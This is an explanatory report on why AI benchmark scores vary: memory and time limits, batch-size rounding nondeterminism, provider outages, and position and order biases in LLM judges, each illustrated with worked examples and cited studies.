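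A tight memory limit can favour some AI models over others. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of Python packages. This works with generous memory but crashes under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. Running all of them under the same tight limit treats them equally, but their scores then reflect how sparingly they use memory as well as their skill.

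The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, providing five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt differences of less than three points on agentic benchmarks until they know the models ran under matching conditions.

In 2026, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0 of its benchmark. The team ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the results, including a time limit of eight hours per task. The best models now rarely run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the maximum length.

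Even with these generous limits, some models are more likely than others not to finish. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the time or length limit. The team hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. The benchmark's new version rules require a fresh run after any change to the resources, so developers can't compare a new score with one from before the change.

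### Why identical prompts can get different answers

Even when a model finishes every task, its answers can depend on how busy the server is. Servers save time by computing many users' requests together, in a "serving batch". Batches are larger when the server is busier, and a batch's size can slightly change the arithmetic behind each answer.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so a sum can depend on how the computer groups the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

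Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI company, explains how batch size affects this grouping. When a batch is large, each core of the graphics processor can add up all the numbers for one request. When a batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. This changes the rounding even though the numbers being added are the same.

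A single user sees different answers because other people's requests determine the size of the batch. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the cores finish their work, but Thinking Machines repeated one large calculation 1,000 times and got the same result every time.

The text of the other requests in a batch doesn't affect the answer. A request's position in the batch usually doesn't either, although it can when software divides the work in certain ways.

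A tiny rounding difference can change a whole answer because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Evaluators often set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable next token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference alone would not have changed a score for factual accuracy.

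The company then rewrote the calculations to group numbers the same way whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the server. In a separate test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### How much rounding changes benchmark scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also compared number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits, and FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven.

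The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of math problems, and the two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
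| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The largest figure is less alarming than it looks because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. A model with an even chance of solving each problem would vary by about nine points through luck. Changing the setup therefore moved the first DeepSeek model's score about as much as random temperature settings might be expected to, even though the temperature was zero.

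On MATH500, over 90% of that model's answers differed somewhere between the BF16 setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its score varied by only about one point, because most wording changes did not affect whether the answer was correct and the rest partly cancelled out.

Rounding can also affect which answers finish. On AIME'24, the length of the first DeepSeek model's answer to the same problem varied between setups, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so the model could reach it in one setup and finish its answer in another.

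Changing the number format alone can have similar effects. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six small models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. Between 49% and 100% of the answers differed, depending on the model and benchmark. Most of them diverged where the two most likely tokens were almost tied.

How much this matters depends on the task. With one Qwen model, 19% of answers to school mathematics problems changed between right and wrong. When the same model wrote code, only 26% of its programs were identical in both formats, but 98% gave the same result when tested.

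A score changes only if more answers move in one direction than in the other. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and 95 of the answers (19%) change between right and wrong. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the score typically moves by about two percentage points. If 60 answers go from right to wrong and only 35 go the other way, the score falls by five points. Chance would rarely produce an imbalance that large, so it would suggest that one setup is worse for the model.

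Yuan and colleagues measured how widely the scores spread, which can't show whether any setup is consistently better. When they let the models answer with some randomness, averaging more runs reduced the spread. For the first DeepSeek model on AIME'24, the variation between setups fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs to 0.4 with 64. They recommend averaging repeated runs or, for a single run at temperature zero, using FP32. Full FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so they also built a version that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

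Agentic tests add more variation, because a small early change can alter the steps the model takes later. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

Noise like this becomes bias if a developer runs a test several times and reports only the best result. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the average. A rival's model that was tested once would seem worse even if the two models were equally good.

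### Server faults and busy hours

A fault in a provider's systems can make a model perform worse for days or weeks. Three such faults affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. It affected few requests at first, but InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault corrupted some outputs, and a third made the system choose poorer responses too often.

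An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 in that hour could have got a lower score than one who tested it a month later. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. With 16% of requests affected, its score would drop by about three points. Asking more questions while the fault continued would make the score more precise but would not remove the drop.

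Users had suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models at busy times. The software developer Willison quoted the company's denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The denial concerns deliberate changes to the model, but a busy server can still lower a score by failing to answer or answering too slowly.

Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that the company had too little computing capacity to meet demand on 21 January 2026, from about 14:00 to 15:26 UTC. Some users of Sonnet 4.5 got more errors and slower responses. An evaluation with a time limit could have lost some of its longer tasks during that period.

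Anthropic reports in its post on infrastructure noise that pass rates on agentic tests seem to vary with the time of day, probably because traffic and incidents affect response times. The company calls this observation anecdotal and has not measured the effect, and there is no good estimate of its size in general. Anthropic suggests running such tests at several times and on several days to average out the variation.

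The date of a run can also affect its score because the software around a model changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less made the model worse at coding.

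None of this affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. But someone who tested Opus 4.6 through Claude Code in February and again in late March would have tested two different systems under the same model name. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. In a broader set run later, the instruction to write less lowered scores by 3% on one test.

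Faults and busy periods distort a comparison most when they affect only one of the models. If an evaluator tests one model on a quiet Sunday and another during an outage, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the outage. Testing both models over the same hours removes much of this problem, but not all, because a slow server lowers some models' scores more than others.

Suppose a task has a 60-minute limit, and one model normally needs 30 minutes while another needs 45. If the server takes 50% longer to respond, the times rise to 45 and about 68 minutes, so only the second model fails. Inspect also allows token limits, which do not depend on server speed but still disadvantage models that write at length.

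## Do LLM judges favour an answer because of where it stands?

Grading can distort the result even when every run finishes under the same conditions. In pairwise grading, many LLM judges favour an answer partly because it comes first or second in the prompt. Evaluators can measure this position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares each pair of answers twice, once with model A's answer first and once with model B's first. Suppose both models answer the same 100 questions. The judge picks A's answer in both orders for 30 questions and B's in both orders for 20. For the other 50, it picks whichever answer comes first.

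| Order | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 80 | 20 |
| B always first | 30 | 70 |
| Average of both orders | 55 | 45 |

An evaluator would report a large win for A if A always came first, and a clear win for B if B did.

In this example, the judge picked the same answer in both orders for half of the pairs, so the share of consistent verdicts is 50%. The bias favours the first answer, which won 150 of the 200 comparisons, or 75%. Evaluators need both figures because a bias towards the first answer in some pairs can cancel out a bias towards the second in others. If the judge had picked whichever answer came first for 25 of the 50 inconsistent pairs and whichever came second for the other 25, each position would have won half of the comparisons, but the share of consistent verdicts would still be 50%.

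The order of the answers also affected Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 350 difficult pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark, presenting each pair in both orders. Jev's verdict changed with the order on 39 pairs. It chose whichever answer came first on 14 of them and whichever came second on 25. These opposite preferences partly cancelled out, so the first answer won 48.4% of all comparisons.

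Some of the changes would happen even if the order stayed the same, as with reordered options. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran each comparison ten times with the same prompt, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. The average flip rate was 6–8% for one judge and about 3% for the other.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract these random changes:

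excess = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change after an exact repetition.

If 12% of verdicts change when the answers are swapped and 9% change when the same order is repeated, the excess is 3 percentage points. This figure can slightly understate the bias, because a random change sometimes undoes a change that the new order caused.

Repeating a prompt cannot replace swapping the order of the answers, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives perfectly repeatable verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the strongest position bias of all, even though it scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on repeated prompts.

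### The first measurements

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the swap test widely known in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 open-ended questions in their benchmark, MT-Bench, twice, which gave pairs of answers of similar quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%.

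Claude-v1's bias was partly towards the name "Assistant A", much as some models favour a particular letter in multiple-choice tests. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the time when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favoured the first position instead, and Vicuna won 51% of the time when its answer came first and 24% when it came second. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect their judgement.

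These results come from older models, and the pairs of answers in the MT-Bench test were unusually close. But the results show that an evaluator could reverse the outcome of a comparison by choosing which answer the judge saw first.

### How much of the inconsistency was random?

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 LLM judges on more than 100,000 comparisons. They measured position consistency, the share of answer pairs for which the judge picked the same winner in both orders, and a direction score from −1 (always the first answer) to +1 (always the second). They also ran a sample of prompts three times each to measure repetition stability, the average share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

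A judge can get a high stability score even when its verdicts involve a fair amount of randomness. If the judge has only two possible verdicts, and two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability *r*, its expected score over three runs is 1 − *r*/2. A judge that tossed a coin would therefore score 0.75 on average. The table uses this formula to convert the MT-Bench scores into how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated.

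| Judge | Changed after repetition | Changed after swap | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | +0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 38% | +0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | +0.18 |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |

Shi and colleagues concluded that the position bias of capable judges is not due to chance. The table supports this for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose verdicts changed far more often after a swap than after a simple repetition. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model, most of the inconsistency could be random. The comparison is rough because the repetitions covered only a sample of the questions.

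The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer (+0.22) on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. GPT-4 slightly favoured the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell from 57% on MT-Bench to 23% on DevBench. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a judge's bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

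### Close answers and clear winners

Position matters most when the judge would otherwise score the answers about the same. Suppose a judge scores answers out of ten but gives the first one an extra point. An answer worth 8 beats one worth 5 in either order. If the answers are worth 8 and 7.5, whichever comes first wins. Swapping the answers changes the verdict only if the gap in quality is smaller than the bonus for position.

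The early experiments fit this description. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 67.5% of cases when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and in 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46% of questions when Vicuna faced ChatGPT, but on only 5% when Vicuna faced the weaker Alpaca-13B.

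Shi and colleagues also found, across many judges, that verdicts were less consistent when the quality gap between answers was small, but this result follows partly from how they measured the gap. They estimated it from a model's win rate and counted each inconsistent verdict as half a win, so inconsistency pulls the win rate towards 50% and makes the gap look small. A win rate of 90%, for example, is possible only if at most 20% of the verdicts are inconsistent. The comparisons with LLaMA and Alpaca are better evidence, because people had other reasons to think those models were weaker.

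Whether two answers are close depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct but hard to identify. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, perhaps because they could usually identify the correct answer.

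When a verdict depends on the order of the answers, it carries little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' single-order verdicts with JudgeBench's answer key. On pairs where swapping the answers would have changed a judge's verdict, the judge agreed with the key 47–51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. On the other pairs, it agreed 60–69% of the time.

### Judges in 2026

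The strongest recent judges show much less position bias. Lukassen and colleagues gave 439 pairs of answers to five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict. Swapping the two answers changed more verdicts than repeating the comparison in the same order, but the difference was at most 6 percentage points. For the two older judges in the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the difference was 21 points for one and 37 for the other.

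Li and colleagues found even lower rates for GPT-6 Astra. When the two answers were swapped, it changed its verdict on 1.5% of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a mix of chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and on 0.9% of the JudgeBench pairs. Li and colleagues counted unusable replies as changes.

The improvement does not extend to every judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, including Jev, that return probabilities without a written explanation. These models are far cheaper than ordinary LLM judges, but all eight had a position bias, even though their prompts included an instruction to ignore the order. The excess was 8 points for Jev and 24 for the most affected model.

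Norman and colleagues found that the favoured position won 50.4% of comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 58% with GPT-5.4, 59% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 69% with Qwen 3 8B. They had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may not apply to normal use. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which had judges compare chatbot answers containing advertising, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges with no clear leaning towards one position in either condition.

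Claude Haiku 4.5 gives similarly mixed results. On MT-Bench, it chose the answer in its favoured position only 54% of the time. But when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these, and whichever came first for only one. The other 113 followed no simple pattern.

### Does reasoning first help?

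LLM judges seem to do somewhat better when they write an explanation before deciding. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's on 56.5% of questions when it wrote its explanation first, compared with 52.7% when it gave its scores first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) concludes that models that reason before judging are better at ignoring superficial features such as length and order.

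But reasoning does not reliably remove the bias. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 18% of its results, even with up to 8,000 tokens for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22% with reasoning and 23% without it, and in both settings the party that came first won only 41% of the time.

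Random variation probably explains some of these changes. The researchers compared them with the models' consistency in deciding the same disputes without any arguments, which was 97% for Sonnet and about 90% for Haiku. That baseline may understate the random variation, because two opposing arguments could make a case closer and the verdict less stable. Repeating the full prompts would have been a better check.

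### Where the bias might come from

An LLM usually uses causal attention, which means it can use only earlier tokens when it processes each new one. A judge comparing two answers can therefore use the first while processing the second, but not the reverse. Position encoding, which represents where each token stands, could create another imbalance because the second answer is closer to the start of the verdict. Training could also teach a preference for one position, for example if the better of two texts usually came first in the training data.

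Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data or the models' left-to-right design caused the bias, but they tested neither. Later results make it unlikely that the design alone is responsible. GPT-4 and ChatGPT favoured opposite positions on the same 80 questions, and several judges favour different positions on different tasks. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, GPT-3.5 switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second, although its design had not changed.

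Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B that return probabilities instead of text. Both had a position bias, but Qwen3.8-27B itself did not when it judged the same pairs. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the extra training, the form of the request, the lack of an explanation or the way of reading out the verdict caused the difference.

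The left-to-right design may thus make position bias possible, while training and the prompt influence its size and direction. To test this, researchers would have to change only the attention or position encoding of one model, which none of these comparisons did.

*Will the Judge Flip?* applied a linear probe, a simple classifier, to each judge's internal activations while the judge compared two answers in one order. For all four judges, the probe predicted whether the verdict would change if the answers were swapped, and did so better than a method that used other information from the same run. The activations therefore contain signs that a verdict is unstable, but the result does not show why.

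### Random order or both orders?

Putting the answers in a random order requires no extra judgments. In the example with 100 pairs, A's expected score would be 55%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points because chance would decide the 50 pairs in which the judge follows the order. With 10,000 pairs of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 0.35 points.

Random order works only if each model appears in both positions about equally often. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that in the published MT-Bench comparisons, Claude-v1 came second far more often than first, while the reverse was true of LLaMA-13B. The judges slightly favoured the second answer overall, so these imbalances affected the models' estimated abilities. Collecting more comparisons with the same imbalances would not have fixed this.

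Judging every pair in both orders balances the positions exactly, but it doubles the cost. Li and colleagues paid about $12 per 1,000 judgements with GPT-6 Astra, so judging 1,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $24. That is small for a published ranking, but it adds up for a developer who uses a judge millions of times.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders usually improves accuracy on individual pairs only slightly. It raised Jev's accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7%, and across the eight typed decision models the change ranged from −0.2 to +3.8 points. Wang and colleagues compared six GPT-4 judgements per question in one order with three in each order. Agreement with people was 60.9% with one order and 62.5% with both, a difference of about one question in 80. We would expect small gains if order mostly changes the verdict on pairs that the judge can't tell apart. The main benefit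 of averaging is a fairer comparison between models, which can shift a great deal even when accuracy on single pairs barely changes.

Some evaluators save money by swapping the order of the answers only when the judge's confidence is low. This would work well for Jev, which changed its verdict after a swap on 46% of pairs where its confidence was below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs where it was at least 0.9. It would work badly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because 52% of its changed verdicts had a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

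### What to do with conflicting verdicts

Zheng and colleagues recommended declaring a winner only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and calling a tie otherwise. In the worked example, this rule gives A 30 wins, B 20 wins and 50 ties. A's score is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 60% if the evaluator leaves ties out and 30% if only outright wins count. Evaluators therefore need to publish their rule for ties along with the score.

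If a judge returns probabilities, the evaluator can average those instead. Suppose it gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 65%, so A wins. This keeps some information that declaring a tie would discard, provided the probabilities reflect the judge's confidence.

### Correcting or retraining the judge

Another approach is to estimate the bias and remove it statistically. A common method extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts who will win from the difference. *DIAL* (2026) describes how such models can include an effect for display order. In its simplest form,

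log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *s*<sub>first</sub> − *s*<sub>second</sub> + *g*.

Here *p* is the chance that the first answer wins, the two *s* terms are the strengths of the models whose answers appear first and second, and *g* is the advantage of appearing first. In the worked example, A wins 80% of the time when its answer appears first and 30% when it appears second, so *g* ≈ 1.12 and the difference in strength is about 0.27 in A's favour. Without the advantage of appearing first, A would win about 57% of the time.

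This is close to the simple average of 55%, but the method can also handle an uneven schedule, as long as the order varies enough to separate strength from position. It assumes that coming first helps equally in every comparison, but in the example, position decided half of the pairs and had no effect on the rest. *DIAL* corrects for position across several judges and also uses a limited number of human comparisons, because a judge can still disagree with people after its position bias is removed.

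Worked examples in the prompt can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. In the MT-Bench study, they raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% and made each call four times as expensive, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes some training methods that reward this consistency in addition to correctness. Rewarding consistency alone would be risky, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

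An LLM judge that grades one answer at a time doesn't choose between a first and a second answer, but the order of the possible scores can still affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour scores at certain positions in the list.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. If one judge leans towards the first answer and another towards the second, their errors partly cancel. But all three judges in *BayesJudge* leaned towards the second summary, DeepSeek-V4-Flash only slightly. Voting would preserve a leaning the judges share, unless the panel also saw the summaries in both orders.

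The same pairs also tend to be difficult for different judges. Across all their bias tests, Lukassen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between which prompts changed the verdicts of typed decision models and which changed those of the 2026 LLM judges. Adding more judges of this sort may therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Having people judge the disputed cases can help more, but it costs more. Wang and colleagues sent the 20% of questions with the most divided verdicts to human annotators. Agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, and the cost rose from $6.38 to $23.10, compared with $30 for one person to judge every question. Part of the gain was automatic, because the annotators' majority verdict was also the answer key.

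### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders removes the advantage of a position, but not a preference for something in the answer itself. Li and colleagues tested Jev in both orders on pairs in which only one answer was right. Its accuracy was 85.4% when the answers had the same style and 76.6% when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. GPT-6's accuracy fell much less, from 91.8% to 90.1%. A judge that favours elaborate writing will pick the elaborate answer in either order, so its verdict will be consistent in the swap test.

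Averaging also cannot recover differences that the judge missed. In the worked example, careful human readers might prefer A's answer in 45 of the 50 pairs where the judge picked whichever answer came first. A's win rate would then be 75% instead of 55%, or 35% if they preferred B's answer in 45 of those pairs. The stronger a judge's position bias, the more averaging pushes every model towards 50%, and a judge that always picked the first answer would rate all models as equal.

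## Do earlier items affect an LLM judge's later grades?

To save money, many evaluators have an LLM judge grade several items together in one prompt (batch grading) or one after another in a single long conversation, instead of sending a separate request for each. These methods are the closest parallel to a parole session because, unlike in a serving batch, each new grade can depend on the text of earlier items and on the judge's own grades for them.

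Earlier items change later grades in these settings. The changes depend mostly on what came before an item, and the one trend that resembles the parole curve came from a list the researcher had sorted.

### Strong or weak items first

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges for threshold priming, in which the quality of the first items shifts the standard for later ones. Earlier research had found this in people who judge search results. The LLMs scored how well passages answered a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch began with either irrelevant passages (official score 0) or excellent ones (3) and ended with passages whose official score was 2.

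The experiment had 20 trials for each of ten queries. With four earlier passages and four final ones, GPT-4o gave the final passages an average grade of 1.67 after irrelevant passages and 1.08 after excellent ones. The final passages were the same in both cases, so their quality cannot explain the gap. But a random order would rarely put four excellent or four irrelevant passages in a row, so the effect should be smaller in ordinary batches.

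The direction of the effect also varied. On a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o scored the final passages slightly higher when they followed excellent ones. Llama 2 70B did the same over all ten queries when each part had eight passages.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told LLM judges to imitate people with particular personalities. A highly agreeable persona reduced priming in all eight settings with Llama 3 70B but in none with GPT-3.5. The study did not measure accuracy, which matters because a judge that gave every passage the same score would show no priming.

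### The same proposals in 200 random orders

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Part of this 6.4-point gap would appear even if the judge had no memory. Each proposal came up once per batch, so after a strong one, the remaining 29 were slightly weaker on average. This can explain at most 3.4 points. Li and Ding's statistical model removes the problem by estimating the quality of each proposal. In its simplest form,

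log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *q* + *βy* + *γf* + *u*.

*p* is the chance of acceptance and *q* is the proposal's quality. *y* is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not, *f* is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the judge's leniency across the whole batch. The weight *β* was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made them less likely to accept the next. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on its previous three, and it also treated the first proposal differently.

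Differences between whole batches mattered more. For GPT-5.4-mini, the estimates imply that a proposal with a 50% chance in a typical batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient, and about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation more severe. Every batch contained the same proposals, so the mix of proposals cannot explain these differences.

### Contrast, anchoring or neglect of the middle?

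Three mechanisms could link an item's grade to the rest of the batch, and they make different predictions.

| Mechanism | Grade after strong items | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: earlier grades pull later ones towards them | Higher | None on the first item |
| Contrast: the judge compares an item with those just before it | Lower | Nearest items matter most |
| Weak use of the middle of a long prompt | No consistent direction | More errors in the middle than at the ends |

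Most of Chen and colleagues' results from 2024 and all three of Li and Ding's judges fit contrast. Llama 2 70B's reversal fits anchoring.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested anchoring more directly by showing the judge a random score that an earlier judge had supposedly given. It concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence. But the scores were supposedly for earlier versions of the same answer. A real score of that kind would be relevant evidence, unlike a score for somebody else's answer.

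In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured the influence of earlier grades separately from that of the other items' text. They stopped five small open models just before the models graded a chosen item, then edited what the models had read or written so far. Replacing only the earlier grades with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, depending on the model and task, and replacing only the other items' text changed 9–26%. A judge that never saw its own earlier grades could therefore still be influenced by the other items.

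When they reordered the other items in a batch of 25, only 4.0% of decisions about the first item changed, compared with 9.9–11.8% for the 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th items. Decisions about the last item were about as unstable as those about items in the middle, which gives little support to the idea that the judge's neglect of middle items is the main cause of these changes. The first item was probably more stable because the judge had not yet written any grades.

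This test measured how stable the grades were, but an item can receive the same wrong grade every time. *BatchPrompt* (2023) measured accuracy at each position in a batch. It rotated each batch until every item had appeared in every position, so each position had the same mix of easy and hard items. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still varied widely between positions.

### A sorted list that looks like drift

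Grades given in long conversations are harder to interpret. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements. The earlier judgements changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, and five had about as much effect as fifty.

Temkit concludes that models drift towards the more common verdict in the history, but the direction of the drift is doubtful. The paper reports a negative score after mostly "no" histories, which by its own formula means that models answered "no" less often. In a separate measurement of two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, "yes" also became more probable after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories.

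Temkit also tested whether the position of earlier judgements matters, by putting five judgements, mostly "no", at the start, at the end or throughout a balanced history of fifty. The answers shifted by 36 to 39 percentage points in all three cases, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. But a fully balanced history had shifted the same two models' answers by 30 and 45 points, so the five judgements may have had no effect in any position. If so, the test can't show whether position matters.

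In another test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, first seven clearly good ones, then seven borderline ones, then seven clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14, about where the clearly bad items began. Temkit attributes the rise to the models' own earlier answers, but a judge with no memory would produce the same curve because the items got worse. The critics said the parole data had the same kind of confounder. Mixing good and bad items removed the trend, but it would also do so for a judge with no memory.

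Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, avoided this problem by reversing the order. Grok graded 50 student reports in alphabetical order in one conversation, in reverse order in another, and then in separate requests. The grades from the two conversations differed clearly from the separate grades but not clearly from each other. The rankings from the two orders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.53, while separate gradings of the full set of 180 reports correlated at 0.67 or better. The study is small, and although Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe the change as drift, they did not show that grades moved steadily as the conversation went on.

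### Accuracy can hide changed grades

The main argument for batch grading is that it costs less, because the evaluator pays for the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of up to 1,000. With batches of 100, six models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and token costs fell by over 80%. Two small OpenAI models lost 27–36 points at the largest batch sizes.

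Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order, so they could not see whether a tweet's label depended on its neighbours. Many labels could change under a different order while accuracy stayed about the same, as with reordered options in a benchmark.

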